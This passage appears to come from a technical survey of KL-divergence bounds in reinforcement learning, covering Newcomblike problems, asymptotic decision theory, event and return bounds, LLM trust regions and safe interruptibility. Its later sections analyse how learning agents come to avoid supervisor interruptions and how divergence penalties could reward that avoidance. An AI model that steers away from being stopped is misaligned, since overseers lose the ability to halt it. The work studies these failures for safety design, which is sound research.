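
### Learning from reward in Newcomblike environments

Bell and colleagues study what value-based reinforcement learning agents learn in such environments. These agents estimate the expected return of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10, and the transparent box is worth 5. Taking one box has an expected reward of 10p, and taking both has 5 + 10p, so taking both is better by 5 at every value of p. But the policy's overall expected reward is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

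They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy and its value estimates become accurate in the limit, that policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it selects is among the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the agent can settle on a policy that earns 5 but never on the one that earns 10.

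The idea of the proof is that an agent that settled on taking one box but kept occasionally trying both would eventually learn that taking both yields 5 more, and would switch. An agent that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition, so the agent could settle on this policy, which is the best one, if it never learned what taking both yields.

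Every continuous environment of this kind has a ratifiable policy, but the agent may not reach one. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where it expects to find the agent. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose between the two cities with equal probability. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value never does this, so it never settles on a policy. A softmax agent chooses randomly but favours actions with higher estimates more strongly over time. In simulations of a slightly altered version of the problem, it settled on the best policy as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which softmax agents almost surely never settle, because learning pushes them away from the only ratifiable policy.

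Even the long-run frequency of each action may fail to converge. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities, simulated agents switched between moves in longer and longer cycles. The paper conjectures that this continues forever but does not prove it.

These results concern unpenalised learners, but a KL penalty does not remove the problem. Suppose the reference takes one box 99% of the time and the penalty coefficient β is 2.5. A value-based learner estimates an advantage of 5 for taking both boxes, so the exponential formula for penalised policies multiplies the reference's odds of doing so by exp(5/2.5), or 7.4. The agent then takes both boxes 6.9% of the time. Training on reward has therefore lowered its expected reward from the reference's 9.95 to 9.65. The divergence from the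 reference is 0.077 nats in the policy term and another 0.077 nats in the environment term.

Bell and colleagues point out that an agent avoids these failures in principle if it learns the expected return of whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected return, and report that it finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. Their agent is a proof of concept that handles only problems with no changing state and a finite number of outcomes.

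### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a proposal for an agent that has to learn how its environment depends on it. Each hypothesis about that dependence is an embedder, a function that takes an agent and returns the payoff, between 0 and 1, that the agent would receive in the decision-maker's place. ADT starts with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of candidate agents. In each round, it discards any embedder whose predicted payoff for ADT itself does not match the payoff ADT expects in reality. It then selects the remaining embedder that predicts the highest payoff for its best candidate, and copies that candidate.

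Success is measured by dominance, where one agent dominates another on an embedder if the other's average advantage per round is zero or negative in the long run. The optimality argument for ADT was meant to show that picking the best candidate in this way dominates every candidate on the list. The argument required fairness, meaning that agents with nearly the same action probabilities receive nearly the same payoff.

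The proof wrongly assumes that if two candidates earn the same payoff, an agent that mixes them will end up behaving like either one. This fails in a game where the agent must match the move of an opponent who uses the same action probabilities. Always going left earns 1, as does always going right, but choosing between them at random earns 0.5. One of ADT's inventors accepted that this step fails but maintained that a similar theorem might still be possible.

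A simpler fairness condition, that agents who take the same action get the same payoff, allows problems that seem unfair as comparisons of decision theories. Suppose a predictor works out which of two boxes a particular decision theory would choose, and puts $1,000 in the other. Everyone who takes a given box gets the same amount, yet followers of that theory always lose. The environment's probabilities still cancel in the KL divergence, because the money is in the same box whichever policy is acting. They no longer cancel if the predictor simulates whoever is actually choosing.

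There is a further dispute about the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* attributes ADT's failure in this game to the embedders ADT receives. In one of them, the "Spoofer", the opponent is an ADT agent that believes it is playing against whichever agent was supplied as input. This opponent swerves when that input is a program that never swerves, so ADT copies the program and crashes into another ADT agent that has done the same.

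Repeated crashes would not necessarily lead ADT to discard the Spoofer, because the Spoofer can correctly predict a crash for ADT and still predict a win for the program that never swerves, even when the two drive identically. ADT's original continuity condition rules out such predictions, since they give different payoffs to agents with the same action probabilities. Whether ADT crashes therefore seems to depend on whether its list may include embedders that violate the condition. The policy term between these two agents is zero, but the environment term is infinite if the opponent always swerves for one and never for the other.

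ADT does not use a KL bound. Its results compare long-run payoffs, and its continuity condition limits only how much payoffs can change. Two agents could therefore satisfy the condition and still produce entirely different histories with the same payoffs.

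## What a divergence bound guarantees about events and rewards

A designer who limits an agent to 10 nats usually wants to know something more concrete, such as how likely the agent is to do one particular bad thing or how much its expected return can change. A limit on the history divergence gives bounds on both, but at 10 nats they are often weak.

### From histories to events

An event is any yes-or-no question about a history, such as whether the child ever asks the father. Let p be the event's probability under the agent and q its probability under the reference. The divergence between the two policies' answers to that one question is

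kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This number never exceeds the history divergence. To see why, suppose an observer learns a history in two stages, first whether the event happened and then everything else. The chain rule splits the history divergence between the stages:

KL(agent || reference) = kl(p, q) + (average divergence of the remaining details, given the answer)

The second term cannot be negative, so the first is at most the total divergence. In the two-step example, where the total is 1.662 nats, the agent asks the father twice with probability 0.5 and the reference does so with probability 0.01. The divergence for that event is 1.614 nats, nearly the total. For the event "asks the father at least once", the probability is 0.55 under the agent and 0.19 under the reference, and the divergence is only 0.320 nats.

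The general result is the data-processing inequality. It holds for anything computed from a history, including omissions, since "the agent never checked with its supervisor" is also an event.

### The event bound

If the history divergence is at most B, then kl(p, q) ≤ B. Expanding the logarithms gives

p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln[1/(1 − q)] − H(p) ≤ B

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the yes-or-no answer. The entropy is at most ln 2 and the middle term is never negative, so

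p ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

The formula above is the single-event case of a more general result that Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) prove in *Fano's inequality for random variables*. The general result averages over many events and many pairs of distributions.

The simple formula slightly overstates how likely the agent can make an event. Solving kl(p, q) = B numerically gives the exact limit. The table shows both values for an event with a reference probability of one in a million, but only the exact limit for one in a trillion.

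| Budget B, nats | Simple formula, q = 10⁻⁶ | Exact limit, q = 10⁻⁶ | Exact limit, q = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.095 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 13.8 | no limit | 1 | 0.53 |

If an event has probability q of one in a million under the reference policy, a KL bound of 1 nat allows the agent to make it happen almost a tenth of the time. A bound of 10 nats allows it about three times in four, and a bound of 13.8 nats, which is ln(1/q), allows it every time.

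If the event depends only on the agent's own actions, some policy reaches these limits exactly. This policy randomly chooses at the start whether the event will happen, with probability p that it will, and then acts as the reference does in histories with that outcome. This makes the second term in the two-stage formula zero. The existence of such a policy does not establish that training on reward will find it.

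Making the event rarer under the reference tightens the bound only slowly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of q. Halving the simple bound at a fixed budget requires squaring q. With a budget of 10 nats, even an event that the reference produces once in 10¹⁰⁰ episodes can have a probability of 4% under the agent. Limiting that probability to 1% would require a q of about 10⁻⁴³⁷. A single long text can be that improbable under a language model, but a type of bad behaviour covers many texts, and their probabilities add up.

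Cohen and colleagues write that this kind of regularisation keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. The event bound supports that claim only when the budget is small compared with ln(1/q), so it doesn't support it for a one-in-a-million event at the 10 or 20 nats per episode that they allowed in their experiment.

Small budgets do much better, but the simple formula hides this. For q of one in a million it never falls below ln 2/13.8, or 5%, even at a budget of zero, when the agent and the reference are identical. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a form without this flaw, based on an inequality due to Ordentlich and Weinberger:

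p ≤ q + √(B / max{ln(1/q), 2})

At 0.01 nats this gives 0.027 instead of 0.051. It is the tighter of the two formulas for this event below about 0.04 nats. The exact calculation is tighter than either and takes almost no computing time. A designer can also invert it to choose a budget. Keeping a one-in-a-million event below 1% requires a budget of at most 0.082 nats, and keeping it below one in a thousand requires at most 0.006 nats.

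### Events that are impossible under the reference

If an event has probability q = 0 under the reference policy, any finite budget keeps it impossible for the agent too. For example, if the reference policy had a hard-coded rule against some action, a designer could rely on the agent never taking that action, even with a budget of 1,000 nats.

Learned reference policies rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) studies agents that stay close to a policy copied from expert demonstrations. In its simplest setting, the copying rule adds one to the number of times the expert took each action. If the expert visits a situation 1,000 times and never takes one of ten available actions, the copy still gives that action a probability of 1 in 1,010. An agent that always takes that action in that situation has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the copy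 there.

### Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

The event bound requires a value for q. Without one, a designer can still limit the difference between p and q, and the largest such difference over all events is the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality is

total variation distance ≤ √(B/2)

According to Canonne (2022), Pinsker's own version was weaker, and Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman independently improved the constant to the best possible value.

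A short proof starts by rewriting the divergence for one event as an integral. For p greater than q,

kl(p, q) = ∫ (p − x) / [x(1 − x)] dx, with x running from q to p

Since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, the integral is at least 2(p − q)². By the data processing inequality, kl(p, q) is at most B, so p − q ≤ √(B/2) for every event. The same argument applied to the event's complement covers the case where p is smaller than q.

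The proof also shows where Pinsker's inequality loses accuracy. For rare events x(1 − x) is far below 1/4. Replacing 1/4 with p, which is also an upper limit on x(1 − x) in this range, gives kl(p, q) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), and hence

p ≤ q + √(2qB) + 2B

If an event has probability q of one in a million under the reference policy and the divergence budget is 0.01 nats, a refined form of Pinsker's inequality limits its probability p under the agent's policy to 0.020, while the standard form gives 0.071. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) covers such refinements and uses them to get much tighter statistical estimates when probabilities are small.

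No probability can differ from another by more than 1, so Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out, at 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality remains below 1 at every finite budget:

total variation distance ≤ √(1 − e⁻ᴮ)

*On f-Divergences* (2018) puts the crossover at 1.594 nats. Pinsker's inequality is tighter below that and Bretagnolle–Huber above it.

| Budget B, nats | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
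|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 0.99998 |

The last entry is technically informative but has no practical use. Both inequalities must hold for every event at once, including events with a reference probability near one half, whose probabilities are much easier to change. At 10 nats, they give no useful limit on the probability of the one-in-a-million event, while the event bound still limits it to 0.76.

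For small KL budgets, Pinsker's bound can't be improved much without knowing q. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, studies the tightest possible bound on total variation distance at a given KL. The data processing inequality reduces the problem to distributions with two outcomes, which a computer can search. At 1 nat, the largest achievable distance is about 0.66, close to Pinsker's bound of 0.71.

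### From events to expected return

Suppose the return always lies between 0 and R. The expected return equals the probability that the return exceeds x, added up over all x from 0 to R. Each of these probabilities belongs to an event, so the agent's value and the reference's differ by at most the total variation distance. Therefore

|agent's expected return − reference's expected return| ≤ R · min{√(B/2), √(1 − e⁻ᴮ)}

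With a budget of 0.1 nats, the expected return can rise or fall by at most 22% of its range. At 1 nat the limit is 71%, and at 10 nats the bound allows almost any change.

The argument applies to any bounded score that depends on the history, not just the return the agent trains on. The score could be the designers' true opinion of how the episode went, so an agent that exploits an error in its reward can lower that score by only a limited amount, even if nobody has found the error.

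A sharper bound is available when the reference policy's average score is close to zero. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that, for any score between 0 and 1, the binary divergence between the two policies' average scores is at most the full divergence. The proof turns the score into an event by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 after the episode. The event happens if the number is no greater than the score, so its probability is the average score. The draw adds no divergence because it is made the same way for both policies.

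For example, if the score measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and the reference policy's average harm is 0.01, a KL divergence of at most 0.5 nats limits the agent's average harm to 0.51 by Pinsker's inequality and to 0.22 by the sharper version.

Some returns have no fixed upper limit, or a limit so high that R is useless. A bound is still possible if extreme returns are sufficiently rare under the reference. Write G for the return and m for its average under the reference. The return is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number λ,

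ln E[exp(λ(G − m))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

where E averages over the reference's histories. This makes the tails of the distribution at least as light as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The derivation uses a third distribution, which multiplies the reference's probability of each history by exp(λ(G − m)) and rescales the results to sum to one. The agent's divergence from this distribution works out as

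KL(agent || reference) − λ · (agent's expected return − m) + ln E[exp(λ(G − m))]

A divergence cannot be negative. For positive λ, the sub-Gaussian condition and the budget therefore give

agent's expected return − m ≤ B/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2B)/σ, which leaves

agent's expected return − m ≤ σ√(2B)

Applying the argument to −G gives the same limit on a fall in return. A budget of 10 nats allows a shift of about 4.5σ. The bound can't be improved under this condition, because shifting a normal distribution by c without changing its spread produces a KL divergence of exactly c²/(2σ²) nats. Any return between 0 and R is sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2, which gives R√(B/2) again.

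The sub-Gaussian bound is much tighter than the range-based bound for long tasks in which rewards average out. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the rewards are independent under the reference policy. The return has a range of 100 but a sub-Gaussian scale σ of only 5. With a KL budget of 0.1 nats, the expected return can change by at most 22.4 according to the range-based bound and 2.24 according to the sub-Gaussian bound.

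The argument requires light tails. Suppose some events have a reward of (ln(1/q))², where q is the event's probability under the reference policy. An event with a one-in-a-million probability then has a reward of 191 but adds only 0.0002 to the reference's expected return. An agent allowed 1 nat of divergence can make the event happen 9.5% of the time and gain about 18. At q = 10⁻⁶⁰, the reward is about 19,000 and the possible gain is about 144. If the environment contains ever rarer events of this kind, a 1-nat bound puts no limit on the expected return.

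### How the bounds grow with length

Suppose the per-step divergence is at most 0.001 nats after every history and an episode lasts 100 steps. Adding the divergences gives at most 0.1 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance between whole histories by √0.05, or about 0.22. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each step first gives a bound of about 0.022 per step, and adding these over 100 steps gives 2.2, which is useless because total variation distance can't exceed 1.

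A biased coin shows why the first method gives a much tighter limit. A coin that lands heads 52.2% of the time has a divergence of about 0.001 nats from a fair one. Over 100 tosses it produces 2.2 more heads on average, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 5. The distributions of counts for the two coins therefore overlap heavily, and the true total variation distance is only about 0.18. The second method ignores this overlap because it adds up the distances for each toss. In general, the first limit grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the second grows linearly.

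Adding the per-step total variation distances gives a tighter bound than applying Pinsker's inequality to the total divergence when the policies differ only in rare actions. Suppose at each step the reference takes some action with probability 10⁻⁶ and the agent takes it with probability 10⁻⁴. The per-step distance is 0.000099, so the distances add up to 0.0099 over 100 steps. The per-step divergence is 0.00036 nats, and Pinsker's inequality on the 100-step total gives 0.13. Adding distances remains better for up to about 18,000 steps. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves both bounds and uses whichever is smaller.

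### Trust-region bounds for language models

Much of the recent work on long sequences concerns a related training problem, which is to estimate from texts written by an old policy how much more reward a new policy would earn. One can estimate the gain by reweighting each token by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. The estimate is accurate for small changes in the policy, but it ignores that the new policy will reach different histories. A trust region is a neighbourhood of the old policy within which a theorem limits the resulting error.

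The classical limit on the error grows with the square of the length. Let T be the number of tokens, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest total variation distance at any token. At one token, the change in policy alters the expected reward by at most 2ε. Before token t, the two policies' distributions over histories differ by at most (t − 1)ε. Multiplying these, with another factor of 2 for comparing averages under two distributions, and adding up over all tokens gives

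error ≤ 4ε² · [0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)] = 2T(T − 1)ε²

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives this quadratic limit for language models, which developers usually train without discounting. The older penalty does not apply there because its factor of 1/(1 − γ)² becomes infinite. The paper also proves a second limit, 4 times the expected sum of the per-token distances, which grows only linearly with sequence length. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) obtains the same pair for flow models, which generate their output over a series of small steps. The quadratic limit is tighter for small changes, and the linear one is tighter for larger changes or longer sequences. If every token has the same distance ε, the linear limit is tighter once (T − 1)ε exceeds 2.

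*Trust Region Masking* tightens these limits further by applying Pinsker's inequality to the divergence accumulated so far, as in the 0.22 calculation above. Its main example has 4,096 tokens and a maximum divergence of 0.0001 nats per token.

| Method | Growth with length T | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 |
| Pinsker on the divergence accumulated before each token | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
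| Total divergence measured as 0.01 nats | T | 8.2 |
| Total variation distances measured as well | T | 4.1 |

The improvement is a factor of about 400, and the paper calls the resulting guarantee non-vacuous. But the largest possible reward in the example is 1, and the theorem proves that the new policy is better only if the estimated gain exceeds 4.1, so it would certify very few real updates in this example.

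A safety guarantee does not require an accurate estimate of the gain. The same limit of 0.0001 nats per token caps the total at 0.41 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the expected reward can change by at most 0.45. With the measured total of 0.01 nats, it can change by at most 0.07. (*Trust Region Masking* measures the divergence of the old policy from the new one, but total variation distance is symmetric, so the inequality applies either way.) This direct bound becomes vacuous after 20,000 tokens at 0.0001 nats per token, and after 200 tokens at 0.01 nats per token.

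Agents that work in turns add another source of error. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares an estimate that treats each turn as one action with an estimate that works token by token. The token-level estimate takes the beginning of each turn from the old policy's output. The upper bound on the difference between the two estimates grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens in a turn.

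*Trust Region Masking* also proposes a training method that discards every text in which the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on mathematical problems, this method kept training stable, while a standard method that clips the probability ratio at each token became unstable. Discarding texts does not by itself make the theorem apply, because the two policies still differ at the histories that produced those texts, and the theorem requires the threshold to hold at every history the old policy can reach. A low acceptance rate shows that this condition fails, and the paper recommends keeping the rate above 70%. Long texts are more likely to contain at least one token over the threshold, so the method tends to discard long chains of reasoning.

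### What the guarantee requires

The reference policy must make the bad event very rare over the whole episode, which is harder than making it rare at each step. If the reference takes a bad action with probability one in a million at each of 10,000 steps, the probability that it does so at least once is about 1%. The agent then needs a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the reference to make the event certain, instead of the 13.8 nats it would need if the probability over the whole episode were one in a million.

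Low probabilities are also hard to verify. If the event never occurs in 1,000 episodes of the reference, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below about 0.003. If q is 0.003, a budget of 1 nat allows the agent to produce the event up to 27% of the time. Showing by testing alone that q is below one in a million would take about three million episodes without the event.

The total divergence must also be correct. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on training with texts from an outdated policy, points out that the penalty in the linear bound is the expected cumulative divergence, not a per-token average. If the environment responds to the policy itself, the total must also include the environment term.

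A per-episode budget also adds up over repeated episodes. At 0.1 nats per episode, an agent can produce a one-in-a-million event in about 12 of every 1,000 episodes, while the reference policy would produce it 0.001 times on average.

The direction of the divergence matters just as much. If a designer limits KL(reference || agent) to B, an event that the reference never produces can still have a probability as high as 1 − e⁻ᴮ under the agent, which is 63% at 1 nat. The theorem in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* bounds the divergence in this direction, KL(expert || copy), so it does not guarantee that the copied policy avoids everything the expert avoids.

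Finally, the policy must affect the probability of harm only through the history that the designer measures, though the harm itself can occur outside that history. If an agent's email leads to an accident a year later, the bound covers the accident as long as the same email, after the same history, would have been equally likely to cause it if the reference policy had sent it. But if the history includes an agent's messages and leaves out the files it writes, two policies could send identical messages and write completely different files with a measured divergence of zero.

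## Safe interruptibility and the divergence caused by interruptions

When a supervisor stops a robot or takes over its controls, the robot does something its own policy might never have chosen. A divergence bound can limit how much such interruptions change its behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong instead asked whether repeated interruptions teach an agent to avoid or seek them. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

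"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when rain catches the robot outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so the robot earns 0. The reward function is correct, but the interruptions change the task. A trip outside now earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so a robot that learns from these rewards stays indoors.

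### The interruption operator

Orseau and Armstrong's first step is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as something the environment does to the agent. Their scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I(h), between 0 and 1, specifies whether to interrupt the agent after history h. It might be 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff or has just received a signal from a remote control, and 0 otherwise.
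- The cap θₜ, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability that an interruption takes effect at step t.
- The interruption policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, supplies the agent's actions during an interruption, such as stopping or stepping back from the cliff.

At each step, an independent random draw with probability θₜI(h) decides whether the interruption takes effect. The interruption operator therefore turns the uninterrupted policy π into a mixture:

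INT(π)(a | h) = θₜI(h) · πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + [1 − θₜI(h)] · π(a | h)

The cap θₜ describes how reliably the agent obeys a press of the stop button. The press itself is an observation, so its probability belongs to the environment. An agent that always stops at a certain point never learns what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θₜ start below 1, even though the button then sometimes fails, and require it to rise to 1 over time.

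Treating interruptions as part of the agent also matters for KL divergence, because the environment then follows the same rule with and without them, and its probabilities cancel as the chain rule requires.

### What "safely interruptible" means

Let V(π | h) be the expected discounted return from following π after history h with no further interruptions, and let π* be the optimal policy for the environment. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, along the histories it generates,

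V(π* | hₜ) − V(π | hₜ) → 0 with probability 1

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these gaps over the first t steps tends to 0. The weak version allows large gaps during exploration as long as they become rare. Both versions compare the two policies after the same history, so an agent that has made an irreversible mistake only has to do as well as is still possible from there.

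Safe interruptibility applies the same test to histories that include interruptions. A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which the gap tends to 0 along the histories that INT(π) generates. This means that even after many interruptions, the agent's own policy should still approach the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

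The optimal policy π* passes because its gap is always zero. The policy that earns the most when interruptions continue can fail, as a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5 shows. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1, while action a earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which earns 0.

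Without interruptions, the best policy is always to choose a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in state 1 is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8, and interruptions never affect it. If θ is at least 0.5, always choosing a earns 1 at the first step, at most 0.5 on average at the second (0.25 after discounting), and at most 1 at each later step (0.5 in total after discounting). These add up to at most 1.75, and the true value is lower because interruptions also affect later visits to state 2.

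An agent that maximises reward under these interruptions therefore stays in state 1. The value of its policy is 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum at every step, so the agent fails even the weak test.

### Which learning algorithms pass

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. After an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, each algorithm moves Q(s, a) a little towards a target:

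- Q-learning: r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

In the two-state example, Q-learning's target for taking a in state 1 always uses the value of the better action in state 2, even when an interruption forces the worse one. Its estimate approaches 2, and the agent keeps choosing a. Sarsa's target includes the forced actions. As θ approaches 1, its estimate for a falls to 1.5 or less, below its estimate of 1.8 for b, so the agent learns to stay in state 1.

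Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. With a small change, Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible in the strong sense. The modified algorithm, "Safe Sarsa", draws the a′ in its update from the agent's uninterrupted policy instead of using the action the agent actually took.

The positive results require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions. This happens, for example, if the agent explores at random with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state and θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The probability that the agent explores and no interruption takes effect is then at least cc′/n. These probabilities sum to infinity over all visits, which is enough to meet the requirement.

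Another theorem covers a much larger class, all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate. For this class, Orseau and Armstrong adapt an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined in 2011. It goes through a fixed list of possible environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random for a while. AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, is unsuitable because it explores too little to be even weakly asymptotically optimal.

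The original agent starts exploring with probability 1/t at step t, so θ would have to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t). If the agent explores more often, at a rate of about 1/(2√t), it is safely interruptible with θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). It is safely interruptible only in the weak sense, because exploration keeps producing gaps, though they become rare. No computer could run this agent, but the theorem shows that even an ideal reward-seeking agent need not learn to resist interruption.

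### A bound on the divergence

These theorems compare values, and the paper states no KL bound. One follows quickly from the mixture formula. Whatever the interruption policy does, the mixture contains a share 1 − θₜI(h) of the uninterrupted policy, so

INT(π)(a | h) ≥ [1 − θₜI(h)] · π(a | h)

The log ratio of π to INT(π) is therefore at most −ln(1 − θₜI(h)) for every action. Adding these limits over the steps with the chain rule gives

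KL(uninterrupted || interrupted) ≤ E[ Σₜ −ln(1 − θₜI(hₜ)) ]

where E averages over the uninterrupted agent's histories. A step with I = 0 adds nothing. A step with I = 1 adds at most 0.69 nats when θ is 0.5. On the universal agent's schedule, the limit rises slowly with t:

| Step t | θₜ | Limit per interruptible step, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.855 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.928 | 2.63 |
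| 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 0.99 | 4.61 |

The total divergence over the first 1,000 steps is at most about 18 nats if I is 1 at every hundredth step, and at most about 1,760 nats if I is 1 at every step.

The divergence falls below the limit when the interruption policy sometimes does what the agent would have done. Suppose the child would ask the father half the time, and an aunt interrupts with probability 0.5 to send the child to the mother. The child then asks the father a quarter of the time. KL(uninterrupted || interrupted) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.75) = 0.144 nats, well under the limit of 0.69. If the history also recorded whether the aunt had stepped in, the divergence would equal the limit.

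The argument limits the log ratio for every history, not just on average, so it is much stronger than an ordinary KL bound. If an episode has at most k interruptible steps and θ is constant, any event with probability q under interruptions has probability at most q/(1 − θ)ᵏ without them. With three such steps and θ = 0.5, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under interruptions is at most eight times as likely without them. The event bound for the same divergence, 2.08 nats, would allow a probability of 0.19.

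A designer could use this result to predict how an agent will behave once interruptions stop. The result requires the environment to be the same with and without interruptions, so it fails if the agent can see that the supervisor has left. It also gives no prediction when θI = 1, because a supervisor who always intervenes never sees what the agent would have done.

In the other direction, KL(interrupted || uninterrupted) is infinite whenever an interruption can force an action that the agent would never take. In the two-state example, the interrupted agent takes b in state 2, which the optimal policy never does. A finite limit on this divergence would rule out the most important interruptions, because stop buttons usually exist to produce behaviour that the agent's own policy would not.

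Random exploration keeps the reverse divergence finite because it gives every action some probability under the uninterrupted policy π. Because KL is convex, the divergence of the mixture from π is at most θI times the divergence of the interruption policy from π. If an agent with two actions explores with probability 1/log t, it takes each action with probability at least 1/(2 log t). On the universal agent's schedule for θ, the upper bound at t = 1,000 is 0.855 × ln(13.8), or about 2.2 nats per interruptible step, and it grows indefinitely as exploration declines.

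### Optimal values with growing divergence

An agent can meet the strictest standard of safe interruptibility while its history divergence grows indefinitely. In the two-state example, an agent that has learned the optimal policy has a value gap of zero after every history. But each visit to state 2 adds −ln(1 − θ) to KL(uninterrupted || interrupted), an amount that increases as θ rises towards 1. At θ = 0.5, the total after 500 visits is 347 nats.

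The two measures can give different results because asymptotic optimality depends only on the reward the agent could get from now on if interruptions stopped, while history divergence adds up every difference the interruptions have made so far.

The reverse case is more worrying. The agent that stays in state 1 to avoid interruptions behaves identically whether or not the interruption mechanism is on, so its divergence is zero in both directions, even though it is the one that fails the test. Penalising the divergence between interrupted and uninterrupted behaviour would therefore favour agents that avoid places where people can stop them.

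### Deleting or reweighting interrupted episodes

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a counterexample to a seemingly simpler remedy, which is to delete every episode that contains an interruption and learn from the rest. At the start of an episode, action b is worth γ/2 and action a is worth γ/3, so b is better. After a, the episode sometimes passes through a state where a supervisor always interrupts. Once those episodes are deleted, all remaining episodes that begin with a earn 2/3. The learner then values a at 2γ/3, prefers it to b, and is interrupted more often than before. The bias remains if the probability of interruption is constant and slightly below 1.

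Deleting the rainy trips would do no harm in the warehouse example, because a trip would have earned a reward of 1 whether or not it rained, so the dry trips are a fair sample. In the counterexample, the deleted episodes are the ones that would have gone badly, so the remaining episodes are a biased sample.

Another remedy keeps all the episodes and reweights them by the ratio of their probabilities under the two policies. Armstrong tests this in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* for agents that estimate an action's value by averaging the returns of whole episodes. The estimates converge to the correct values if θ is 1 − 1/log n in episode n, but can fail to converge if θ rises as fast as 1 − 1/(n log n).

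In the failure example, the uninterrupted agent takes two actions equally often, one earning −1 and the other −3, so the correct value is −2. Interruptions force the second action, so the first becomes increasingly rare, though it still occurs infinitely often. When the first action occurs in episode n, that episode has a weight of n log n, which eventually exceeds the combined weight of all earlier episodes with the second action. Each time this happens, one version of the estimate jumps towards −1 and the other falls far below −2.

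Such an episode has weight 1/(1 − θ), and the logarithm of this weight is the per-step term in the KL bound. At episode 1,000 this term is 1.93 nats on the slower schedule and 8.84 on the faster one. A large divergence therefore makes it hard to infer uninterrupted behaviour from interrupted data.

The method also relies on interruptions being independent. Suppose an agent passes through two states in an episode, and the supervisor tosses a coin to decide in which one to intervene. Each state has an interruption probability of one half, but the agent is always interrupted in one of them. Armstrong shows that reweighting can then fail even though θ never rises. If the uninterrupted agent would always act differently from the interruption policy in both states, KL(uninterrupted || interrupted) is infinite, whereas with independent interruptions it would be 1.39 nats.

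### Several agents learning together

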